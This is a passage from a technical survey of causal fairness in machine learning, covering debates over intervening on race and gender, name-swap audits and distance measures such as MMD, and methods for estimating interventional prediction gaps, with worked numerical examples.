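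The intervention also need not be as drastic as the notation suggests. The equations model people independently, so setting A = 1 for everybody gives the same distribution as changing one randomly chosen person at a time in a society that otherwise stays the same. We therefore don't have to imagine a world without men, in which the meaning of sex would certainly change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that changes to individuals are easy to imagine, but they deny that such changes isolate the effect of the category.

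Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race could make sense of the claim that Nora, a rejected applicant, would have got in if she had not been Latina. People who think races do not exist cannot accept the claim. People who think race exists through relations of power arguably cannot vary it separately from those relations. That leaves the view that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

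They describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race while everything else stays the same. This fits the input-flipping test better than Kusner and colleagues' definition, under which the descendants of A also change. But both raise the question of what exactly to change. Kasirzadeh and Smart suggest that modellers work through a list of ten kinds of assumption before using counterfactuals, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

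### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, defends the do notation against a related complaint from the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman. They had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because losing weight through diet may affect health differently from losing it through exercise. Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) refers to an ideal intervention, not to diet or exercise. This intervention sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity.

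His examples are persuasive for physical quantities. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its temperature, its volume or the amount of gas, yet the pressure clearly affects how bumpy a ride is. Researchers can also estimate the effect of smoking on cancer from experiments that vary only cigarette advertising. They want the effect of smoking itself because it is stable across societies, whereas people's response to advertising varies. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) applies the same reasoning to race, and argues that the ideal intervention provides useful information about the effects of things that people can change.

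Pearl concedes that real interventions have side effects, so the effect of obesity may differ from the effect of any actual policy. He also assumes that the analyst can list the factors that make up obesity, whereas the factors that make up race are in dispute. Pearl has a good answer to people who say that race cannot be a cause because nobody can manipulate it, but Kohler-Hausmann had already set that argument aside. An instruction to change race and leave everything else intact does not specify what counts as "everything else".

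### Changing what a decision-maker perceives

Another reply is to change what the decision-maker believes about the applicant instead of changing the applicant. Kohler-Hausmann credits the clearest version to the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, who treat perceived race as the cause and the decision-maker as the person it affects. An experimenter can change a perception, and the change happens at a definite time, so the analyst can treat everything earlier in the applicant's life as background and adjust for it.

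Rahmattalabi and Xiang bring this approach to machine learning. They call a process fair if the average decision is the same under either perception, and they require the analyst to specify when and how the perception changes. In the hiring example, changing the perceived gender at the start of the interview gives a gap of 4 points. Changing it after the rating but before the interviewer fills in the gender field gives a gap of 1 point. Choosing a later time makes the estimate easier to defend, because the analyst can adjust for more background information, but it treats any earlier discrimination as legitimate. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their method depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

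Adjusting for anything that happens after the perception causes a different problem. An analyst who compares men and women with the same interview rating will miss the interviewer's bias, because the rating already contains it. Kohler-Hausmann gives an example from a case against a sheriff in North Carolina. The government's expert analysed 20,059 traffic stop forms to see whether Latino drivers received harsher treatment after being stopped. The judge objected that the analysis did not account for factors such as how drivers responded to the police. But drivers respond after officers have seen them, and their response may depend on how the officers have treated them so far.

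A later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024), argues that perceived race raises the same difficulty as race itself, because perceiving a person as Black involves more than registering skin colour. It cites experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when a Black person did it, and more likely to classify someone as white if they wore high-status clothes.

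Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to a study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at similar rates when the alleged offences and the number of previous arrests were the same. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the same record can mean different things for different suspects. A prosecutor who believes that Black people are at greater risk of arrest may find a clean record more surprising in a Black suspect than in a white one. Whether equal charging rates show fair treatment then depends on whether prosecutors ought to treat equal records equally, which is a moral question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers should state and defend their answer to that question, not that they should stop testing for discrimination.

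In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) proposes changing signals of race rather than race itself. An experimenter can change a name or a photograph, but Weinberger accepts that causal analysis alone cannot settle whether something counts as a signal of race, since this also depends on sociological and moral judgements.

### Changing only the later variables

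*Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) avoids intervening on the sensitive attribute, partly because of Kohler-Hausmann's objection to interventions on race and gender. It instead describes a world in which the attribute has no effect on the outcome, and changes the variables that come after the attribute to match that world.

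The method replaces each woman's value with the value of a man who has the same rank among men. For a woman with strength score s and training e, the analyst first works out her rank among women with the same training:

p = P(S ≤ s | E = e, A = 1).

The replacement is the score s* that has the same rank among men with that training:

P(S ≤ s* | E = e, A = 0) = p.

Suppose scores are normally distributed, with an average of 52 and a standard deviation of 5 for untrained women, and an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 for untrained men. A woman who scores 57 is one standard deviation above the average for women, so her new score is 70, which is one standard deviation above the average for men. A woman who scores 47 moves to 50. The replacement keeps the two women in the same order but raises the first score by 13 points and the second by 3.

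The analyst repeats this for each later variable, using the new values of the earlier ones, and finally for the true outcome. In Bothmann and colleagues' example from German credit records, the variables are loan size, savings and credit risk, all compared among people of the same age. They then train a predictor on the adjusted data, and adjust each new applicant's data in the same way before making a prediction. Comparing a person's predictions with and without the adjustment shows how much that person loses in the real world.

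The method requires the analyst to choose a reference group and convert women's values to men's, men's to women's, or both to something in between. Bothmann and colleagues regard these choices as equally valid and report that the choice mainly shifts everybody's predictions. They also assume that the causal graph is correct, and describe this assumption as untestable and perhaps optimistic.

This probably does not fully escape the objection, because the graph still has separate arrows from gender to savings and to loan size, and so still treats them as effects of gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also doubt that a comparison with an imagined world, in which Black families have the same distribution of wealth and neighbourhoods as white families, can show whether a practice is discriminatory in the actual world. The method is easier to defend as a proposal for how to treat people than as a measurement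 of the effects of gender.

### Race as a summary of finer details

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race partly consists of social facts but deny that this rules out a causal model. They compare race to the colour of an object. If a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, one can say that it did so because the object was red or because the object was crimson. An object can't be changed from red to blue and stay crimson, but this isn't a problem as long as "red" and "crimson" are in separate models, with a rule that translates shades into colours.

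They propose the same arrangement for race. A detailed model contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and so on, and a simpler model contains race. Intervening on race means changing the details so that the translation rule gives a different race. The simpler model is a good summary if changing the details and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing race. All the changes in detail that produce the same change in race should therefore have roughly the same effect on the outcome, just as the bird ignores differences between shades of red.

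That requirement is hard to meet. In the hiring example, changing the field lowers a woman's score by 1 point, and changing both the field and the interviewer's perception lowers it by 4. If both interventions counted as changes of gender, gender would have no single effect on the predictor. Mossé and colleagues concede that their framework does not determine which details belong to race or which comparison is morally relevant. An analyst who uses it must write these decisions down, so that other people can challenge them.

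### What a change of name sets

Experimenters most often signal race or sex by changing a name. Mossé and colleagues discuss a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, and a better résumé raised the callback rate more for white-sounding names.

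Because the experimenters assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the difference. What the names conveyed is less clear. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which Black-sounding names also led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. A name can suggest age as well, since names go in and out of fashion. Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that changing an applicant's postcode instead of the name would have produced a different result, even though both can signal race.

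The same uncertainty arises when a tester changes the name in a prompt to a language model that screens job applications. Suppose the model takes 2 points off for names it associates with Black applicants and 3 points off for names it associates with working-class families. Replacing a white middle-class name with a Black working-class one lowers the score by 5 points, while replacing it with a Black middle-class one lowers it by 2. A tester who treats class as separate from race will match the names on class and report a 2-point penalty for race. Someone who thinks beliefs about class are part of how people perceive race may count some of the other 3 points as racial discrimination too.

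Matching names on class and age, and using many names for each group, makes one unusual name less likely to determine the result. Stating the applicant's race or sex in the prompt avoids some of the ambiguity of names, but real applications seldom include such a statement, and the model may respond to it differently. Rahmattalabi and Xiang explain that when an attribute can be signalled in several ways and the data do not distinguish them, the estimated effect is an average over all of them. If a tester combines names, pronouns and explicit statements, the average therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

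Changing the name on a résumé leaves the applicant's schools, previous jobs and gaps in employment the same, although being born into a different group might have changed all of them. A language model could give a résumé the same score whichever name is on it and still fail the basic condition, if it gives lower scores for career breaks, which women take more often than men.

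## From two distributions of predictions to one number

Once an analyst has decided what an intervention changes, the causal model gives a distribution of predictions for each value of the sensitive attribute. These distributions almost never match exactly, so the analyst needs to measure how far apart they are. Researchers use several distances, and the choice of distance can change which of two predictors is rated fairer, even when the distributions are known exactly.

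### Differences in means and probabilities

The simplest distance is the difference in mean prediction, or mean gap:

|E[Ŷ | do(A = a)] − E[Ŷ | do(A = a′)]|,

where E stands for the average. For yes/no predictions, this is the difference between two rates, such as the 0.10 in the university example. It then captures the whole difference, because the rate fixes the distribution. Zuo and colleagues use the mean gap for a predictor of loan default, comparing interventions that set the borrower's age to 23 and to 30.

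Scores are harder to reduce to one number because two different distributions can have the same mean. Suppose a lender's predictor gives everyone a score of 0.5 under do(A = 0), but gives half of them 0.2 and the other half 0.8 under do(A = 1). Both means are 0.5, so the mean gap is zero. But if the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.6, it approves nobody under the first intervention and 50% under the second. With a cut-off of 0.4, it approves everybody under the first and 50% under the second. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean gap is the average difference in approval rates across all cut-offs in that range, so differences in opposite directions cancel.

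This also happens with real data. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on US census data with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's mean predictions. The means became almost equal, but the distributions still had visibly different shapes. They therefore propose taking the absolute difference between the shares of each group above a cut-off, and averaging it across all cut-offs from 0 to 1. In the lender example, approval rates differ by 0.5 for cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.8 and are equal elsewhere, so this average is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

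An average can still hide a large difference at the cut-off that the lender actually uses. Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, take the largest difference at any cut-off instead, which is 0.5 for the lender. They compared two predictors on the Adult data. The first had the smaller average difference, 0.066 against 0.072, but its largest difference was 0.24, against 0.14 for the second. The maximum is the safer choice for an auditor who doesn't know where the cut-off will be. (Both papers compare groups as observed, but the same formulas work for interventional distributions.)

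Zuo and colleagues define an approximate version of fairness by comparing the probability of each separate prediction. A predictor has ε-approximate interventional fairness if

|P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X_ad = x_ad)) − P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X_ad = x_ad))| ≤ ε

for every prediction y, every pair of values a and a′, and every value x_ad of the admissible attributes. Setting ε to zero gives the fixed-set condition. The smallest ε that a predictor satisfies is its largest difference in probability, which for yes/no predictions is just the difference in rates.

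This definition ignores how far apart two scores are. If everyone scores 0.50 under one intervention and 0.51 under the other, the largest difference in probability is 1, the worst possible value. If the scores are spread evenly over 500 values below 0.5 under one intervention and 500 values above 0.5 under the other, the largest difference is 0.002, even though the distributions don't overlap. With continuous scores, each value has probability zero, so every predictor passes. Zuo and colleagues use a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, in their experiments with continuous predictions.

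### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes account of how close scores are to one another. It starts with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two predictions. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls.

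Let X and X′ be two predictions drawn independently from the first distribution, and V and V′ two drawn from the second. The formula, as given in *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(V, V′)] − 2E[k(X, V)].

The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. A result of zero implies identical distributions only if the kernel is "characteristic", as *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) notes. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so with it MMD is above zero whenever the distributions differ, even if their means are equal.

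In the lender example, let σ = 0.3. Under do(A = 0), everyone scores 0.5 and the average similarity is 1. Under do(A = 1), two randomly chosen people have the same score half the time, with similarity 1, and scores of 0.2 and 0.8 the other half, with similarity 0.135. The average is 0.568. Between the two distributions, every pair of scores is 0.3 apart, with similarity 0.607. So

MMD² = 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.607 = 0.35,

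and MMD is its square root, 0.60.

For yes/no predictions the formula becomes much simpler. Let p and q be the rates of positive predictions under the two interventions, and write c for k(0, 1), the similarity of a yes and a no. Two predictions from the first distribution differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and each disagreement lowers the similarity from 1 to c. The three averages are therefore:

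E[k(X, X′)] = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − c)

E[k(V, V′)] = 1 − 2q(1 − q)(1 − c)

E[k(X, V)] = 1 − (p + q − 2pq)(1 − c)

Substituting them into the formula leaves

MMD² = 2(1 − k(0, 1))(p − q)².

For yes/no predictions, MMD is the difference in rates multiplied by a constant that depends on the bandwidth σ. The university's gap of 0.10 gives an MMD of 0.089 with σ = 1 and 0.141 with σ = 0.3. Reporting MMD therefore adds no information and makes the gap harder to interpret.

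### Choosing the bandwidth

For scores, the bandwidth can change which predictor looks less fair. The table shows MMD² for the lender's predictor and for a second predictor that gives everyone 0.5 under one intervention and 0.6 under the other.

| Bandwidth σ | Same mean, different spread (the lender) | Everyone's score rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.50 | 1.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0011 |

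The lender's predictor has the larger gap in the middle row and the smaller gap in the other two. With a very narrow kernel, any two different scores count as almost completely dissimilar, which brings back the problem with comparing exact probabilities. With a very wide kernel, MMD² is roughly the squared mean gap divided by σ², so a difference in spread barely affects it.

Analysts usually set σ to the median distance between all pairs of predictions in the combined sample, a rule called the median heuristic. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, describe it as a safe choice in many circumstances but say there is little theory to explain why. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compared it with fixed bandwidths from 0.1 to 10 in simulations. The smallest and largest bandwidths were noticeably worse at detecting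 real differences, while the median heuristic was about as good as the best fixed value.

Those results concern detecting a difference, not measuring its size. If a developer shrinks every prediction to a tenth of its value, the mean gap and the median distance both fall to a tenth, so MMD stays the same. The median rule usually fails for yes/no predictions, because at least about half of all pairs agree and the median distance is then zero.

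Some researchers combine several bandwidths. Chikahara uses six, from 0.5 to 16 times the median. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) starts from the average squared distance instead of the median and adds several Gaussian kernels together. The MMD² for a sum of kernels is the sum of their separate MMD² values, so a longer list of bandwidths gives a larger score for the same predictions. The definition of σ also varies. Zuo and colleagues divide the squared distance by σ instead of 2σ².

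Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing for Causal Fairness*, point out that the same MMD can reflect different degrees of closeness. They divide MMD² by a quantity that, for a Gaussian kernel, is

4 − E[k(X, X′)] − E[k(V, V′)].

Normalising puts the score between 0 and 1 and gives a difference more weight when the predictions within each distribution are tightly bunched. The user can also choose a tolerance for small differences. If a language model rates photographs of men at 73% and of women at 73.5%, the model could count as unfair under a standard test for any difference, although few people would think the difference large enough to matter. The normalised score still depends on the bandwidth, σ. When everyone gets 0 under one intervention and 1 under the other, the score is 1 − k(0, 1), which is only 0.39 if σ = 1.

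### Comparing each person's two predictions

Li and colleagues define fairness as equality between two distributions, but they measure unfairness as the root mean squared difference between predictions under the two interventions. Writing Ŷᵢ(a) for person i's prediction under do(A = a), this is

√[(1/n) Σᵢ (Ŷᵢ(a) − Ŷᵢ(a′))²].

The paired difference ranges from 0 to 1 when predictions are between 0 and 1. Unlike the other distances, it requires both predictions for each person, so it can't be calculated from the two distributions alone. In the earlier example, where changing A reverses everyone's prediction but half the predictions are still positive, MMD is 0 and the paired difference is 1.

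The university example shows how much the paired difference can depend on how predictions are paired. The predicted pass rates are 0.70 and 0.60. In the structural causal model, each student keeps the same noise under both interventions, so registering a disability changes the prediction for 10% of students and the paired difference is √0.10 ≈ 0.32. But the same two rates could arise if 70% of predictions changed, 40% from pass to fail and 30% from fail to pass, which would make the paired difference √0.70 ≈ 0.84.

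An analyst can calculate this measure in a simulation, where the equations and the noise are known. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, a predictor that uses only variables unaffected by A scores 0.000, which suggests that each simulated person keeps the same noise across interventions. With fresh noise for each intervention, even a perfectly fair predictor would usually score above zero. Calculating the measure for real people requires the same kind of assumption as counterfactual fairness. If the paired difference is zero, the distributions must match, but they can also match when it is large.

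### Several groups and several admissible values

If the sensitive attribute has more than two values, or if the analyst also fixes admissible attributes, the analyst has many pairs of distributions to compare. Suppose an employer treats strength as admissible and records it at ten levels. Men and women have the same predicted hiring rate at nine levels, but their rates differ by 0.5 at the tenth. The average gap is 0.05, while the sum and the maximum are both 0.5.

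Zuo and colleagues' definition of ε-approximate fairness requires every gap to be small, so it uses the largest gap. For training with several admissible values, though, they suggest averaging the gaps, so a predictor could have a small average and still fail their definition by a wide margin. Chikahara adds up the gaps over all pairs of groups and all admissible values. If the causal graph leaves several candidate adjustment sets, the method calculates this total for each set and takes the largest. A drawback of summing is that the total grows with the number of groups, even if no pair is further apart.

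The number of pairs also grows quickly: 20 groups make 190 pairs. Chikahara avoids comparing them all by comparing each group with the barycentre, an equal mixture of all the groups' distributions. Write P_a for the distribution of predictions under do(A = a), P̄ for the barycentre and N for the number of groups. Then

Σ_a Σ_a′ MMD²(P_a, P_a′) = 2N Σ_a MMD²(P_a, P̄).

This works because a kernel turns each distribution into a point in a space with many dimensions, and MMD is the straight-line distance between two of these points. For any set of points, the squared distances to their centre determine the sum of the squared distances between all pairs.

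For example, suppose three groups have positive prediction rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. We can leave out the constant factor 2(1 − k(0, 1)), which is the same on both sides. The squared differences between pairs are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.49, which add up to 0.78, or 1.56 when each pair is counted in both orders. The barycentre has a rate of 0.5. The squared differences from it are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16, which add up to 0.26, and multiplying by 2N = 6 also gives 1.56.

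The shortcut is exact only for squared MMD. With unsquared differences, the left side of the example would be 2.8 and the right side 4.8. Chikahara's main text introduces MMD as the unsquared distance, but the proof in the appendix uses the square. The penalty used in training also drops the factor 2N. This doesn't change which predictor has the lowest penalty, but with four groups it makes the penalty eight times smaller than the sum over pairs.

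### Why published scores cannot be compared

The lender's predictions give very different numbers depending on the distance:

| Distance | Range for predictions between 0 and 1 | Lender's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Average difference across cut-offs | 0 to 1 | 0.3 |
| Largest difference across cut-offs | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest difference in the probability of one score | 0 to 1 | 1 |
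| MMD, σ = 0.3 | 0 to 1.41 | 0.60 |
| MMD², σ = 0.3 | 0 to 1.99 | 0.35 |
| Paired difference | 0 to 1 | 0.3 |

Papers often call their chosen distance simply "unfairness". Li and colleagues report an unfairness of 0.506 on the Adult data for a model that uses every feature and has no fairness constraint. Chikahara reports 0.030 for the same kind of model on the same data. These values are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues use the paired difference and intervene on sex, while Chikahara uses MMD and intervenes on both gender and race, which gives four groups.

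The causal assumptions differ too. Li and colleagues learned a partly directed graph from the data, randomly chose a fully directed graph compatible with it, and simulated people from linear equations fitted to that graph. Chikahara reweighted real records using a graph from earlier research. Sample size can also cause differences, because common estimates of MMD² tend to be too high in small samples.

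The same problem applies when two scores are similar. Both papers treat disability as the sensitive attribute in data from the Open University, and their unconstrained models score 0.088 and 0.061. These numbers are on different scales, so their closeness is not evidence that the papers agree.

Both scales are also hard to translate into effects on people. If the predictions on the Adult data were all yes or no, a paired difference of 0.506 would mean the intervention changed about a quarter of them, since 0.506² is 0.256. A score of 0.030 for one pair of groups, calculated with a single narrow kernel, would mean a difference in rates of about 2 percentage points if it were MMD and 12 points if it were MMD². Percentage improvements in MMD also can't be compared with those in MMD² from another paper, because halving a difference in rates halves MMD but divides MMD² by four.

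Chikahara also plots the difference in the probability of a positive prediction between a baseline group and each combination of gender and race in the Adult data. These differences still depend on the causal graph, but in any paper a difference of 0.1 means ten more positive predictions for every hundred people.

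## Estimating the gap when the causal graph is known

An auditor examining a real predictor has people's records and, in the best case, a correct causal graph, but not the equations that produced the records. Part of the problem is already solved, because the auditor can run the predictor on any input. If X stands for all the features apart from A, then

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = Σₓ P(Ŷ = y | A = a, X = x) P(X = x | do(A = a)).

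The first factor in the sum is the predictor itself, so the auditor only has to estimate the second, which is the distribution the features would have if everybody had A = a.

If A has no causes in the graph and shares no hidden causes with other variables, the features of people who already have A = a follow the distribution under do(A = a), so the auditor can compare the groups directly. Zuo and colleagues rely on this when they test predictors on the records of 395 school students. Their graph gives sex no parents, so the female students in the test set serve as a sample under do(sex = female), and the male students as one under do(sex = male). They warn that the result may not be very accurate because the two samples contain only 19 and 20 students. When something does affect A, as age affects registered disability in the university example, the auditor has to correct for it.

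### Back-door paths and adjustment sets

A back-door path is a route through the graph from A to the prediction that starts with an arrow pointing into A and can then follow arrows in either direction. The university example has one: disability ← age → prediction. Back-door paths carry association that A does not cause. An adjustment set is a set of variables that removes this association when the auditor averages over them correctly.

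Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives a test for such sets called the back-door criterion. A set passes if it contains no descendant of A and blocks every back-door path. Comparing only people of the same age blocks the path through age. But a collider, which is a variable where two arrows on the path meet, blocks the path by itself, and comparing only people with the same value of it opens the path.

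Because of colliders, adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. In one of Pearl's examples, a variable Z₃ affects both the treatment and the outcome. Two other variables affect Z₃: Z₁, which also affects the treatment, and Z₂, which also affects the outcome. Adjusting for Z₃ alone leaves the estimate biased, because Z₁ and Z₂ become associated among people with the same Z₃, which links treatment and outcome by a new route. Adjusting for Z₃ together with either Z₁ or Z₂ removes the bias. Pearl therefore warns against the common practice of adjusting for everything measured before the treatment.

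A's parents are always a sufficient adjustment set if the graph has no hidden common causes. In the university example, this means adjusting for age. Chikahara points out that blocking the back-door paths from A to each feature also blocks those from A to the prediction, because A can affect the prediction only directly or through the features. The same adjustment set can therefore be used for every predictor trained on the same features, so the auditor does not have to choose a new one whenever the developer retrains the model.

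Some valid adjustment sets fail the back-door criterion. *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) gives a criterion that every valid set satisfies. It excludes only variables on a causal path from A to the outcome and the descendants of those variables, whereas the back-door criterion excludes all descendants of A. The difference rarely matters for auditing a predictor, because any descendant of A that the predictor uses is on such a path.

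### Averaging over strata

Let Z be the adjustment set. The first way to estimate the interventional distribution is the adjustment formula:

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z).

In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) call this standardization, also known as g-computation. The auditor divides the records into strata by their value of Z, finds the rate of positive predictions among people with A = a in each stratum, and averages the rates, weighting each by its stratum's share of the whole population.

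At the university, half the class is in each age group, so the rate under do(A = 1) is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60, as given earlier. If the auditor used the ages of the disabled students instead of those of the whole class, the result would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54, which is the observed rate, unadjusted for age.

A formula in Chikahara's main text invites this mistake. It averages over the adjustment variables and the remaining features together, conditional on A = a, which taken literally gives 0.54. The derivation in the appendix has the correct version. With R for the remaining features and no admissible attributes, it is

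P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_r P(r | a, z) P(Ŷ = y | a, z, r).

The adjustment variables keep their overall distribution because A does not affect them. The remaining features follow their distribution among people with A = a and Z = z, because A may affect them. The weights Chikahara uses in the experiments match the appendix, so the problem is in the notation.

To see what the inner sum does, suppose the university's predictor does not use disability at all. It uses age and whether the student handed in the first assignment late (L = 1), and it predicts a pass with probability

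0.85 − 0.2Z − 0.5L.

Suppose also that 30% of students with a disability hand it in late, compared with 10% of other students, regardless of age. Averaging over L within each group gives 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.70 for younger students with a disability, and the other three rates also match the original example. The gap is still 0.10, although all of it now comes through late work.

An auditor who adds late work to the adjustment set will find no gap. Late work is a descendant of disability, so adjusting for it is the same mistake as comparing men and women with the same interview rating. Adjusting for late work but not age gives a gap of 0.08, which comes entirely from age even though it is close to the right answer.

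Adjusting for a descendant can also produce a gap when the true gap is zero, by opening what *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) calls new spurious paths. In the earlier hiring example, being a woman lowers the strength score by 8 points, vocational training raises it by 5, and the predictor that uses only training is fair under all three definitions. Suppose that half of each sex has training and that the scores have normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. Among applicants who score exactly 60, about 75% of women but only 38% of men have training, because a woman is more likely to need training to reach that score. An auditor who compares men and women with this score will wrongly conclude that the predictor favours women.

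### Inverse probability weighting

The second method reweights people instead of averaging over strata. Each person with A = a receives the weight

w = 1 / P(A = a | Z = z),

and everyone else receives zero. The probability in the denominator is called the propensity score. People who are unusual for their stratum count for more, since they have to represent all the people in it who have a different value of A.

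| Students | Number | Probability of their A, given age | Weight | Predicted passes | Weighted passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or under, no disability | 450 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 360 | 400 |
| Over 50, no disability | 300 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 180 | 300 |
| 50 or under, disability | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 35 | 350 |
| Over 50, disability | 200 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 100 | 250 |

The 50 younger students with a disability now count as 500, and the 200 older ones also count as 500, which restores the age mix of the whole class. The rate is (350 + 250) / 1000 = 0.60 under do(A = 1) and (400 + 300) / 1000 = 0.70 under do(A = 0).

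Weighting and averaging give identical answers here because the example has only two strata. With a dozen adjustment variables, most strata would contain very few people, so the auditor would need a statistical model to make estimates for them. Averaging requires a model of the predictions given A and Z, while weighting requires a model of A given Z, for which Chikahara uses a small neural network with 64 hidden units. The auditor does not have to model late work or any other remaining feature, because each person keeps their real record.

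The same weights work for a whole distribution. To estimate MMD², the auditor replaces each average similarity in its formula with a weighted average. For example, the similarity within the distribution under do(A = a) becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ vⱼ k(Ŷᵢ, Ŷⱼ),

where k is the kernel and each v is a person's weight divided by the total of the weights. Comparing all pairs is slow with many records. Chikahara therefore converts each prediction into 128 randomly chosen cosine functions of it and takes their weighted averages, so that the work grows in proportion to the number of people instead of its square. This is how the paper scores predictors on the records of 32,593 Open University students.

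Very large weights let a few people dominate the result and make it unstable in small samples. Clipping weights above some limit can reduce both problems. When Chikahara clipped the largest 1% to 5% of weights in each training batch, the results on simulated data changed little. But clipping introduces some bias. If the auditor limited weights to 5 in the table above, the younger students with a disability would count as 250 people instead of 500. The new total would be 750, so the rate would be 425 / 750 = 0.57, and the gap would rise from 0.10 to 0.13.

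### Simulating the intervention

A causal graph also allows the auditor to build an artificial population. Without any intervention, the joint distribution of the variables is the product of each variable's distribution given its parents. Pearl shows that an intervention on A deletes A's own factor from this product and sets A = a in all the others. An auditor can therefore simulate do(A = a) as follows:

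1. Fit a model of each feature given its parents, using the real records.
2. Set A to a for every artificial person.
3. Draw the features in causal order, so that each feature's parents already have values.
4. Run the predictor on the completed records.

The auditor repeats this for another value of A and compares the two samples of predictions. Unlike weighting, this method uses everyone's records to fit the models, and the auditor can draw as many artificial people as needed.

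In their experiments with artificial data, Zuo and colleagues fit Gaussian distributions to the features and draw 1,000 people for each intervention. Real records need more flexible models because many features are categories or have irregular distributions. For the school records, they model continuous features with mixture density networks, which are neural networks that output a blend of several distributions, and discrete features with tables of probabilities. They generate 395 artificial students of each sex. They draw features such as age and school first, and later draw alcohol consumption and study time, which sex affects in their graph.

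The drawback of simulation is that any of the fitted models can be wrong. Suppose men and women both average 60 on a strength test and their scores are normally distributed, but the standard deviation is 10 for men and 5 for women. An employer's predictor selects anyone who scores at least 70, which is 16% of men and 2% of women. If the auditor's model allows the average to differ by gender but uses the same standard deviation for everyone, that standard deviation will be about 7.9. The predictor will then select 10% of each simulated group, and the auditor will see no gap. Collecting more data would not help. The auditor would find the gap with either of the other two methods, because both use the predictions for real applicants.

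Zuo and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by repeating their experiments with people drawn from the true equations. The results barely changed, whether the equations were linear or nonlinear, with functions such as sines and hyperbolic tangents. The nonlinear result is more encouraging because Gaussian models suit linear equations well. With real data, the true equations are unknown, and the best available check is to compare artificial people with real ones. For the school records, Zuo and colleagues illustrate the fit with plots of school, address, internet access and travel time. None of these is a descendant of sex in their graph, so the plots provide little evidence of how well the model fits the features through which sex could produce a gap.

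An auditor can reduce the risk by simulating fewer features. Intervening on A does not change the distribution of features that are not descendants of A, so the auditor can copy those from real records and simulate only the descendants. In the school example, this leaves four features to simulate: weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time.

### Fixing admissible attributes as well

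Some definitions of interventional fairness also fix admissible attributes, such as the department in a college application. The auditor then has to deal with back-door paths into those attributes too. Chikahara does this with a single weight,

1 / P(A = a, X_ad = x_ad | Z = z),

which works if one set Z is a valid adjustment set for both interventions together.

Sometimes there is no such set. In a graph that Salimi and colleagues use for college admissions, gender affects applicants' hobbies, and hobbies affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. The auditor has to adjust for hobbies, because they create a back-door path from department to the decision. But hobbies also carry part of gender's effect, and averaging them over all applicants would remove that part. The solution is to average them over applicants of one gender at a time. With G for gender, D for department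 and H for hobbies,

P(Ŷ = y | do(G = g), do(D = d)) = Σ_h P(Ŷ = y | G = g, D = d, H = h) P(H = h | G = g).

Salimi and colleagues prove a version of this formula for any number of interventions. The corresponding weight for the two interventions here is 1 / [P(G = g) P(D = d | G = g, H = h)], where the denominator has one factor for each intervention. Simulation needs no special treatment. The auditor sets the gender, draws hobbies for that gender, and then sets the department regardless of the hobbies.

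### Groups that do not overlap

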